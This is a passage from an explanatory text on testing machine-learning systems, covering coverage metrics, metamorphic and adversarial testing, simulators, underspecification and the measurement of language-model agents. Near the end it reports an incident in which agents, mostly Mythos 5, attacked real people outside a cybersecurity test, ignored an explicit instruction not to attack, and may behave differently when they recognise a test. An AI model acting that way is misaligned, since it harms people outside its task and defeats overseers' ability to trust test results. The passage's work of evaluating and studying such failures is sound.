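Their argument uses a network that tells faces from cars. Suppose one neuron responds to noses, another responds to red, and the network mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. Testing on ordinary photographs will probably never reveal this mistake, because few show clowns. Neuron coverage wouldn't reveal it either, because a pale nose in one photograph and a red car in another activate both neurons without testing a red nose.

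The small three-ReLU network from the discussion of proofs has the same problem. Its output reaches 1 at the point (1, 0), which violates the requirement y ≤ 0.9. The test (0.6, 0.5) activates the first and third ReLUs, and (0.5, 0.6) activates the second and third, so the two tests together give 100% coverage with a threshold of zero. Both outputs are 0.2, which meets the requirement, so the tests do not reveal the violation.

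DeepXplore still exposed thousands of errors in 15 networks. The program takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image to raise coverage and make the networks disagree. When they disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image. Because the program searched for disagreement and coverage together, its success doesn't show that coverage helped. Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause a mistake.

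Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether test suites with higher neuron coverage find more errors. They modified two standard attack programs by adding a term that rewards spreading activity across more neurons, then generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results.

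The negative correlations may arise because an attack that also has to raise coverage has less freedom to cause errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using coverage as a target than against high-coverage test suites in general. But other studies that only compared test sets found no useful relationship either. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 sets of 1,000 images and found a correlation of −0.54 between a more elaborate coverage measure and the share of adversarial images in the set. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

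### Newer coverage measures

Researchers responded with better measures, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen. NLC, a prominent one from 2023, drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) that NLC isn't really a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite tests everything the smaller one did.

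NLC's designers addressed this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, it ends at 62.5 if the small outputs come first and at 100 if they come last. On real networks, Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times and got scores that differed by up to 10.42%. They also reject the premise behind much of this research, that a test suite that triggers many errors should have high coverage. A suite made up only of strange cases may find many faults and still leave ordinary driving untested.

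Coverage rises because the input is new, and hardly depends on whether the model gets it wrong. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Antidote or Placebo?* with a control that most earlier studies lacked. They slightly altered sentences given to language models and compared the changes that caused an error with those that didn't. On a measure that counts neurons pushed outside their expected range, harmless changes raised coverage by 19.3 percentage points in one family of models, and changes that caused errors raised it by 19.8. Across all measures and models, the average difference was about 0.3%.

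Coverage rose with the variety of the test set in 26 of 33 configurations, so it is a reasonable way to detect a repetitive test set if the computation is feasible. It does not help with features that the network never learned. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases.

### Metamorphic testing

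Often nobody knows the exact right answer. For a photograph of a bend in the road, many steering angles would be acceptable, and even an expert couldn't name the best one to the degree. Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking how two answers relate. The steering angle should barely change if the same scene gets slightly darker:

|s(x) − s(T(x))| ≤ τ

Here x is the image, T darkens it, s is the network's steering angle, and τ is a tolerance of a few degrees. If the network steers 10° left for the original and 8° right for the darker copy, the difference is 18° and at least one angle must be wrong. DeepXplore found a similar case in a network built to Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, although by comparing networks. The car correctly turned left in one image but turned right into the guardrail in a slightly darker version.

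Later tools use a wider range of changes. DeepTest applies geometric transformations to the camera image, and DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow. The relation can also require an output to change in a certain direction. For a system like SMIRK, putting a pedestrian in front of the car should never make it brake less. *AutoMT* (2025) uses a language model to extract relations from traffic rules, such as slowing down in a school zone. It then has to find suitable starting scenes, since a motorway scene can't test the school-zone rule.

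Metamorphic testing can still miss errors that a network makes consistently. If the network steers 10° right in both the original and altered images, it satisfies the relation even when that steering would hit the guardrail. The relation can also be wrong. Careful drivers slow down in heavy snow, so a tool that expects the same speed in snow will report good driving as a fault. A metamorphic relation is a partial specification, and someone has to validate it like any other.

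### Searching for adversarial inputs

An adversarial search looks for a counterexample to local robustness within a distance ε of a given input. A widely used method, projected gradient descent, tries to solve

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the image, y its correct label, δ the change to the pixels and L a measure of the network's error. The program calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that makes the error worse, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. In text, the search swaps letters or words. Ren and colleagues give an example in which misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" makes a model decide that two different questions mean the same thing.

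A successful search of this kind is conclusive, but a failed one could mean either that the network is robust or that the search was too weak. The method follows the local slope of the error, so it can stop at a small peak and miss a higher one nearby. In some networks there is no slope to follow. If a network first rounds every pixel value, for example, a tiny change usually has no effect, and the search stays where it started even if a larger change within ε would cause an error.

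In SoundnessBench, a strong attack program missed all 206 planted counterexamples, so an engineer relying on that attack would have wrongly called those cases robust.

Researchers have repeatedly presented networks or defences that resisted the attacks available at the time, and others have then designed an attack for that particular defence and found errors that the first search missed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a better search can only lower that limit. Testers also can't apply the 3/n rule to 30,000 failed searches as if they were 30,000 clean trials, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

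### Driving tests in simulators

Companies run most of their dangerous scenarios in simulators because they can't put real pedestrians at risk. These tests often aren't perfectly repeatable, though they should be. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) repeated tests with identical starting conditions in CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, and found that the results varied significantly between runs. In a close encounter, even a small difference in a car's position can turn a near miss into a collision.

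Software engineers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a third of the scenarios run in the driving simulator CARLA were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a much lower rate of 1% to 5%, depending on what counts as a failure. Physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel can contribute to flakiness, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026).

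The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests. This made it easier to build a dataset, but it is risky when judging safety because a scenario that sometimes ends in a crash may be one where the car has almost no margin. Such scenarios can be run repeatedly instead. If a car crashes in one run out of five, a single run misses the problem 80% of the time, while ten runs reveal it 89% of the time. But repetition takes a lot of computing time. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA scenarios took about 13 minutes each, so 30,000 single runs would occupy one computer for nine months.

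Test results can also depend on the simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes a replication of driver-assistance tests in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, which produced different results. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites several other studies with inconsistent results across simulators and proposes trusting a result more when two simulators agree.

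There is some evidence that testing in more than one simulator helps. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators and gave priority to failures that appeared in both. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin better than either simulator alone, but a digital twin is itself a virtual model. Two simulators can also agree because they leave out the same thing. If neither models how reflective strips look in headlights, neither will reproduce the failures that Kidd and Spivey saw on the test track.

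### From the simulator to the road

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes flakiness, which is variation between simulated runs, from the reality gap, which is the difference between a simulated result and its real counterpart. A simulator can give the same result every time and still differ from what happens in real driving. Flakiness makes the gap harder to measure because testers first have to work out which simulated result to compare with the real one.

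*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) provides the most direct comparison of real driving with pure simulation, simulation that includes some physical vehicle components, and mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual surroundings. Only mixed reality reproduced the failures seen in real driving, and it came closest to real driving on every measure of behaviour, actuation and perception. The researchers stress the value of keeping real sensor data in the test.

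Pure simulation can still be useful. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) judged whether a simulator was adequate for a particular purpose. One that is good enough to test how a car plans a lane change may be unsuitable for testing its camera, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. For emergency braking, a simulator would therefore be more reliable for testing when the car brakes than for testing whether it recognises a person ahead.

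### Equal scores, different behaviour

The most common test of a learned model uses held-out data, which are labelled examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models with the same held-out score can behave quite differently on other data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

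Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If the data show a growth rate of 0.2 a day, β = 0.25 with D = 20 fits, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both models match everything observed so far, but under the standard equations the first predicts that 48% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 5%. Which model a computer returns can depend on the values where it starts its search.

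To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same code. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They also prepared 30 versions of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images, varying only the last stage of training. They then stress-tested the models on images with realistic defects and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets, in percentage points.

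| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet models' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 models would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images, compared with half a point on the ordinary test. Choosing the model with the best held-out score wouldn't have helped, because that score showed no clear correlation with accuracy on the damaged images.

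Pixelation lowered the ResNet models' scores by 56 points on average, far more than the difference between any two models, and on ObjectNet the models scored nearly the same. An engineer who reads only about the effect of the random seed could miss the larger problem, that all these models did badly. But models with similar average scores can still disagree on individual images. Two ResNet models gave different answers to 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

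Whether the problem is the training data or underspecification affects the remedy. With some training data, a model becomes more accurate by learning the wrong behaviour. In one well-known case, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a model learned to rely on the ink. Because the marks helped predict the labels, any model trained for accuracy on that data would tend to use them. With underspecification, some of the equally accurate models behave well, but nothing in the training procedure favours them.

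The medical experiments are closer to real use. The team trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed in the final stage of training. The versions' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on images from familiar types. Two versions differed clearly in calibration on the new type, though they were nearly identical on the four familiar ones. Ten models for skin conditions also seemed to differ in accuracy on one skin type, but that evidence is weaker (p = 0.03, from an analysis the researchers call exploratory).

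Researchers trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury using the records of 703,782 patients. On held-out data, the models' scores were close, ranging from 34.6 to 36.6 on the team's measure. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, which should have little effect on a model that relies on the patient's physiology. Performance fell, and the models' scores differed more. Two models that differed only in their random seed changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. Language models similarly varied in how strongly they linked occupations with gender.

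### What a held-out test can support

A good held-out score is still evidence that a model will be accurate on more data from the same source. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, explain that the score doesn't guarantee that the model meets any other requirement, even when the training procedure could have produced one that meets them all. Engineers have to test those requirements separately. This fits Ashmore and colleagues' advice that verification data may include examples chosen to check a particular requirement.

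A stress-test result also applies only to the set of weights that was tested. If a company retrains its pedestrian detector with a new seed and gets the same held-out score, it can't assume that last month's result in fog still holds. Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another, since D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different tests were often only loosely related. The problem is probably larger in practice than in their experiments, which mostly changed only the seed, because engineers also vary the learning rate, the hardware and much else.

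### The case for testing

Despite these limits, testing has practical advantages that proofs currently lack. It runs the actual software, works on a model of any size, and can uncover problems that nobody had thought to specify, as the tests with crash-test dummies in reflective clothing did.

When a test fails, engineers get a specific input that they can replay, study and add to the training data. DeepXplore found each error in about a second on an ordinary laptop, and retraining on its images improved accuracy by up to 3%. D'Amour and colleagues also used tests to discover that their equally accurate models differed. After seeing how much the kidney models depended on the time of day, they trained one without that information in a preliminary experiment, and it did just as well on the held-out patients.

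## Measuring language models and agents

Nearly all the evidence about how language models behave comes from running them and examining the results. A language model takes in text and extends it one token at a time. People use the same model to draft letters, fix software and answer medical questions. An agent is a language model that a program has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, so that the model's output can trigger actions.

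### Why proofs have little to offer so far

A verifier needs a specification of what counts as correct output. For a request such as "write a polite reply to this complaint", thousands of replies would be acceptable, and nobody can write a formula that identifies them. Some results are easy to check, such as whether an agent refunded the right amount. For the rest, testers rely on human readers or another language model to judge the output, and both make mistakes.

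The number of possible inputs is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and many real prompts are far longer. For image models, the usual substitute for checking every input is to check local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. This suits text poorly, because inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit that should change the answer.

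With agents, each action also changes what the model sees next. If each step of a 50-step task independently has a 99% chance of going right, all 50 go right only about 60% of the time. A capable agent can notice and correct a mistake, so its actual success rate may be higher, but testers have to run whole tasks to find out.

### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program then picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token.

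A single answer can therefore miss harmful answers that a model gives only some of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to obtain someone's bank details. For each request, they recorded one answer at temperature zero, then drew 10,000 random answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one answer rated harmful by a model trained as a judge.

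| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each answers every request once. When each answers every request 10,000 times, the shares of requests that get at least one answer judged harmful differ by ten percentage points. These shares also depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark 63% of the requests as getting a harmful answer, even for a model that never produced one. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, but some of the rarest "harmful" answers may still be the judge's errors.

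Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice but doesn't make the answers fully repeatable. A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can slightly change the total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can determine which one the program picks, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

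Rabanser and colleagues ran every task in their study of agents five times at temperature zero, and agents that could solve a task often did so in only some of the runs. Besides batching, they list the scheduling of parallel calculations as a possible cause. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so ordinary sampling may cause some of the variation in those models.

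Wording also matters. The same team had a language model rewrite each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, as when one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". Some models did noticeably worse on the rewritten instructions. Oddly, most still did well when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the names and formats of data fields. The team's measure divides accuracy on the rewritten instructions by accuracy on the originals, so an agent gets a perfect score even if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

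An agent's score reflects both the model and the software around it, often called a scaffold. The scaffold determines which tools the agent has and how it receives their results. When a task's history grows too long for the model to take in, the scaffold typically replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues without whatever the summary leaves out. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each set of tasks and warn that others could produce quite different results.

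Finally, a company that hosts a model can change it without changing the model's name, and customers can't inspect the weights to find out. Retraining an image classifier after changing only the random seed can alter its behaviour under stress, so there is little reason to assume that an updated language model behaves as the old one did. The websites and databases an agent uses also change. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests over time.

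### What an average hides

Suppose two agents attempt each of 100 tasks eight times. The first has a 90% chance of success on every attempt. The second always succeeds at 90 of the tasks and always fails the other 10.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved at least once in eight tries | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Tasks solved all eight times | 43% | 90% |

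The 43% is 0.9⁸. Researchers call the second row pass@8 and the third pass^8. Companies that want to show what a model can achieve tend to prefer pass@8, while a customer whose agent processes refunds cares more about pass^8.

The first agent is better when a programmer can check each answer automatically, for example by running the code, because it will solve almost every task after a few tries. Without such a check, retrying doesn't help because nobody knows which attempt to keep. The second agent's failures are at least easy to find, since running each task once identifies the ten to give to a person.

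Rabanser and colleagues turn this difference into a score. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task, its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

This measure equals 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the measure means little without the agent's accuracy. It slightly overstates consistency when the number of runs is small. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and sometimes all have the same result.

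### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test built around consistency. It contains 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

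Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all versions of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the model that scored 92.4% as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the share of question groups solved at least once was 8 to 80 percentage points higher than the share solved consistently.

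For the best models, the drop is roughly what arithmetic would predict. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. So the test mostly shows how a 3% error rate affects someone who needs every answer to be right, rather than revealing a new weakness in these models.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. A company could therefore let an agent read invoices as text but have a person check anything it reads from a photograph.

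The percentages don't carry over to easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, so models should make fewer errors on ordinary easy questions. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which may have made the selected questions a little harder for later Google and Anthropic models.

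### Two years of agents

Agents have become more capable much faster than they have become reliable, according to Rabanser and colleagues. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to simulated customers and changing bookings in a database.

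Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This measure averages scores for consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to say what an agent normally does. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

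The agents' confidence estimates did become better calibrated, and the newest models broke the airline's rules less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers leave such violations out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

Two sets of tasks provide limited evidence for a claim about a whole industry, and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The weights in the overall score are also a matter of choice. The finding that agents fail intermittently at tasks they can do is more robust because it doesn't depend on those weights.

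### One model, several scores

Errors in a benchmark can change a model's score even when the model's behaviour stays the same. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that every model they tested was more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

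The agents' confidence estimates also looked better on the sound tasks. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence appears overconfident if a faulty answer key marks it wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same answer every time is consistent however the key marks it.

A larger discrepancy comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, while it was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity exercise, some of them acted against real people outside the exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes this happening in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, testing Mythos 5 with a single run would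 have missed the problem 79% of the time.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran two follow-up experiments, both entirely simulated. The first resumed the original task just before the harmful step. The second placed eight models in 100 new scenarios and left each model to reach the harmful step on its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often took the harmful step in the first experiment but never carried out a full attack in the second.

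The two results are consistent given the experiments' different starting points. In the second experiment, the reasons for stopping in GPT-5.5's written reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, most of which had already been removed in the first. The 0% may mainly reflect how hard the attack was, so on its own it is weak evidence that the model respects the limits of its task. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such models could cause more trouble where acting is easier.

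### Models that recognise a test

A language model can behave differently during a test if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It amounts to a distribution shift that the testers create, because the signs of a test are part of the model's input.

In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted a full attack in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5, two later Anthropic models. But the later models also mentioned much more often in their reasoning that the task might be a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence how much of the improvement would remain outside a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of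 the test explains the improvement.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that treats the other people in a scenario as simulated may do things to them that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra attempted a full attack in 32% of runs, and in 89% of them its reasoning stated that its tools were returning made-up results. This was true, so the 32% figure is hard to interpret.

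Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence, because in the original incident Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, often on grounds that did not support the conclusion. If a model can mistake real people for simulated ones, its belief that it is in a simulation does little to excuse what it does there.

Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. When the researchers added information showing that the person affected was real, Mythos 5 increasingly answered, if asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was outside its task. It attacked just as often. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack to the summary it was working from, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. (With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

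A model may identify a test when asked, even if it didn't bring it up unprompted. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the idea that a scenario was testing its conduct in 2% of cases during the task, but it identified such a test in 45% when asked afterwards what the scenarios were for. UK AISI ran separate experiments on whether models would sabotage safety research and found no spontaneous sabotage by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7. However, every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked to, so AISI can't rule out that awareness influenced the result.

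A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken a statistical claim about its behaviour. If a model behaves well in 100 independent tests, the failure-free formula gives an upper bound of 3% on its rate of misconduct. But if it recognised 80 of them as tests, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 20 clean tests support an upper bound of only 14%. In practice nobody knows which tests to discard, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

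### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A failure that occurs once in a million requests will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000. If a model answers a million requests a day, the same failure happens once a day on average. Researchers have found several ways to estimate such rates without running millions of tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability p that each test request produces a bad answer, even when no bad answer has appeared. They then look at how p grows among the riskiest requests. Suppose that the riskiest request in every 100 has p = 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in every 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase:

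| Riskiest request in every | Exponent | Probability of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

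The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For safety decisions, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the risk of the riskiest request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests.

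A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that accurate can still distinguish a failure expected daily from one expected once in several years. The larger weakness is that the forecast assumes test requests and real requests come from the same source. Each line is also based on ten data points, so an unusual test set can make the forecast inaccurate. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but only a rough guide to whether an answer would help someone do harm.

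Angell and colleagues estimate how often a language model gives harmful answers by sampling from a version that gives them more often. They produce this unsafe version by altering the model's internal calculations, then weight each sampled answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each was 1,000 times less likely from the original model, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers with no harmful ones would only rule out rates above 0.6%.

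This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Its estimates can be wrong if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original gives. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of extreme resource use without such access. Its estimates for 12 models varied greatly with the model and the mix of prompts, so a single rare-event figure means little without a description of the prompts.

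OpenAI has the advantage of being able to test models on real conversations. Before releasing a model, it takes past conversations with an earlier one, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply, and counts instances of the kinds of misconduct it cares about. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, from August 2025 to March 2026, and compared its estimates with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, it recorded the forecasts before seeing the outcome, so it could not adjust them afterwards.

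*OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of about ten. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical error would put it at 15 or at 6.7. In the GPT-5.4 study, when a kind of misconduct became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI researchers report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance.

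Replaying past conversations also reduces evaluation awareness. Models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, and much more often in traditional tests. This is a strong argument for testing on realistic material, although replay doesn't help with uses that no past conversation contains.

The method can't measure how often the rarest events occur. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had gone through one model without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 430,000. At a million requests a day, that could still mean more than two failures a day. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't check such forecasts, because companies can't freely share private conversations. It has been exploring whether public collections of chats could be used instead.

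### What repeated, varied tests can support

A harmful action in a test is evidence that the system can take it, even if the test was meant to measure something else. AISI's exercise in July 2026 was meant to measure skill, and AISI's security staff discovered the misconduct when they noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. In the 100 scenarios that followed, six of the eight models attempted a full attack at least once, which showed that the behaviour wasn't a one-off.

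Tests can also support favourable claims if they have enough tasks as well as enough repeats. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, the standard error (typical sampling error) of its average score is 3 percentage points with one run per task and about 1 with eight. If an agent has the same average but always passes some tasks and always fails the others, the standard error stays at 3 points because repeating a task always gives the same result. Running each of 100 tasks eight times is therefore worth between 100 and 800 independent trials. With only the 26 sound tasks in τ-bench, the standard error for the second kind of agent would be 6 points, too large to rank closely matched models by their averages.

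Repeating a test shows how consistent an agent is, adding new tasks shows how far its score is likely to carry over, and rewording the tasks shows whether the score depends on particular phrasing. A team that does all three could reasonably claim, for example, that a particular version of a model with a particular scaffold completed 94% of 500 refund requests, including reworded ones, in all five runs and never paid out more than was due. Such a claim is specific enough for another team to repeat the test and find it wrong, though it is far from a guarantee.

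*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs, reporting each measure separately, and adding runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly. Setting the minimums first prevents a team from choosing them to fit its agent's results. The right minimums depend on who reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

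## What deployed systems have shown

Systems in service meet situations nobody thought to test, and their failures become visible. Field data can also show whether the evidence from before release was reliable. Driving and medicine have some of the best public records, because US rules require companies to report driverless-car crashes, recalls and serious problems with medical devices.

### Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

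By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes its crashes alongside an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which one of its moving taxis hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
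|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The intervals here come from the number of Waymo crashes alone. They treat the human rate as exact and assume that crashes are independent.

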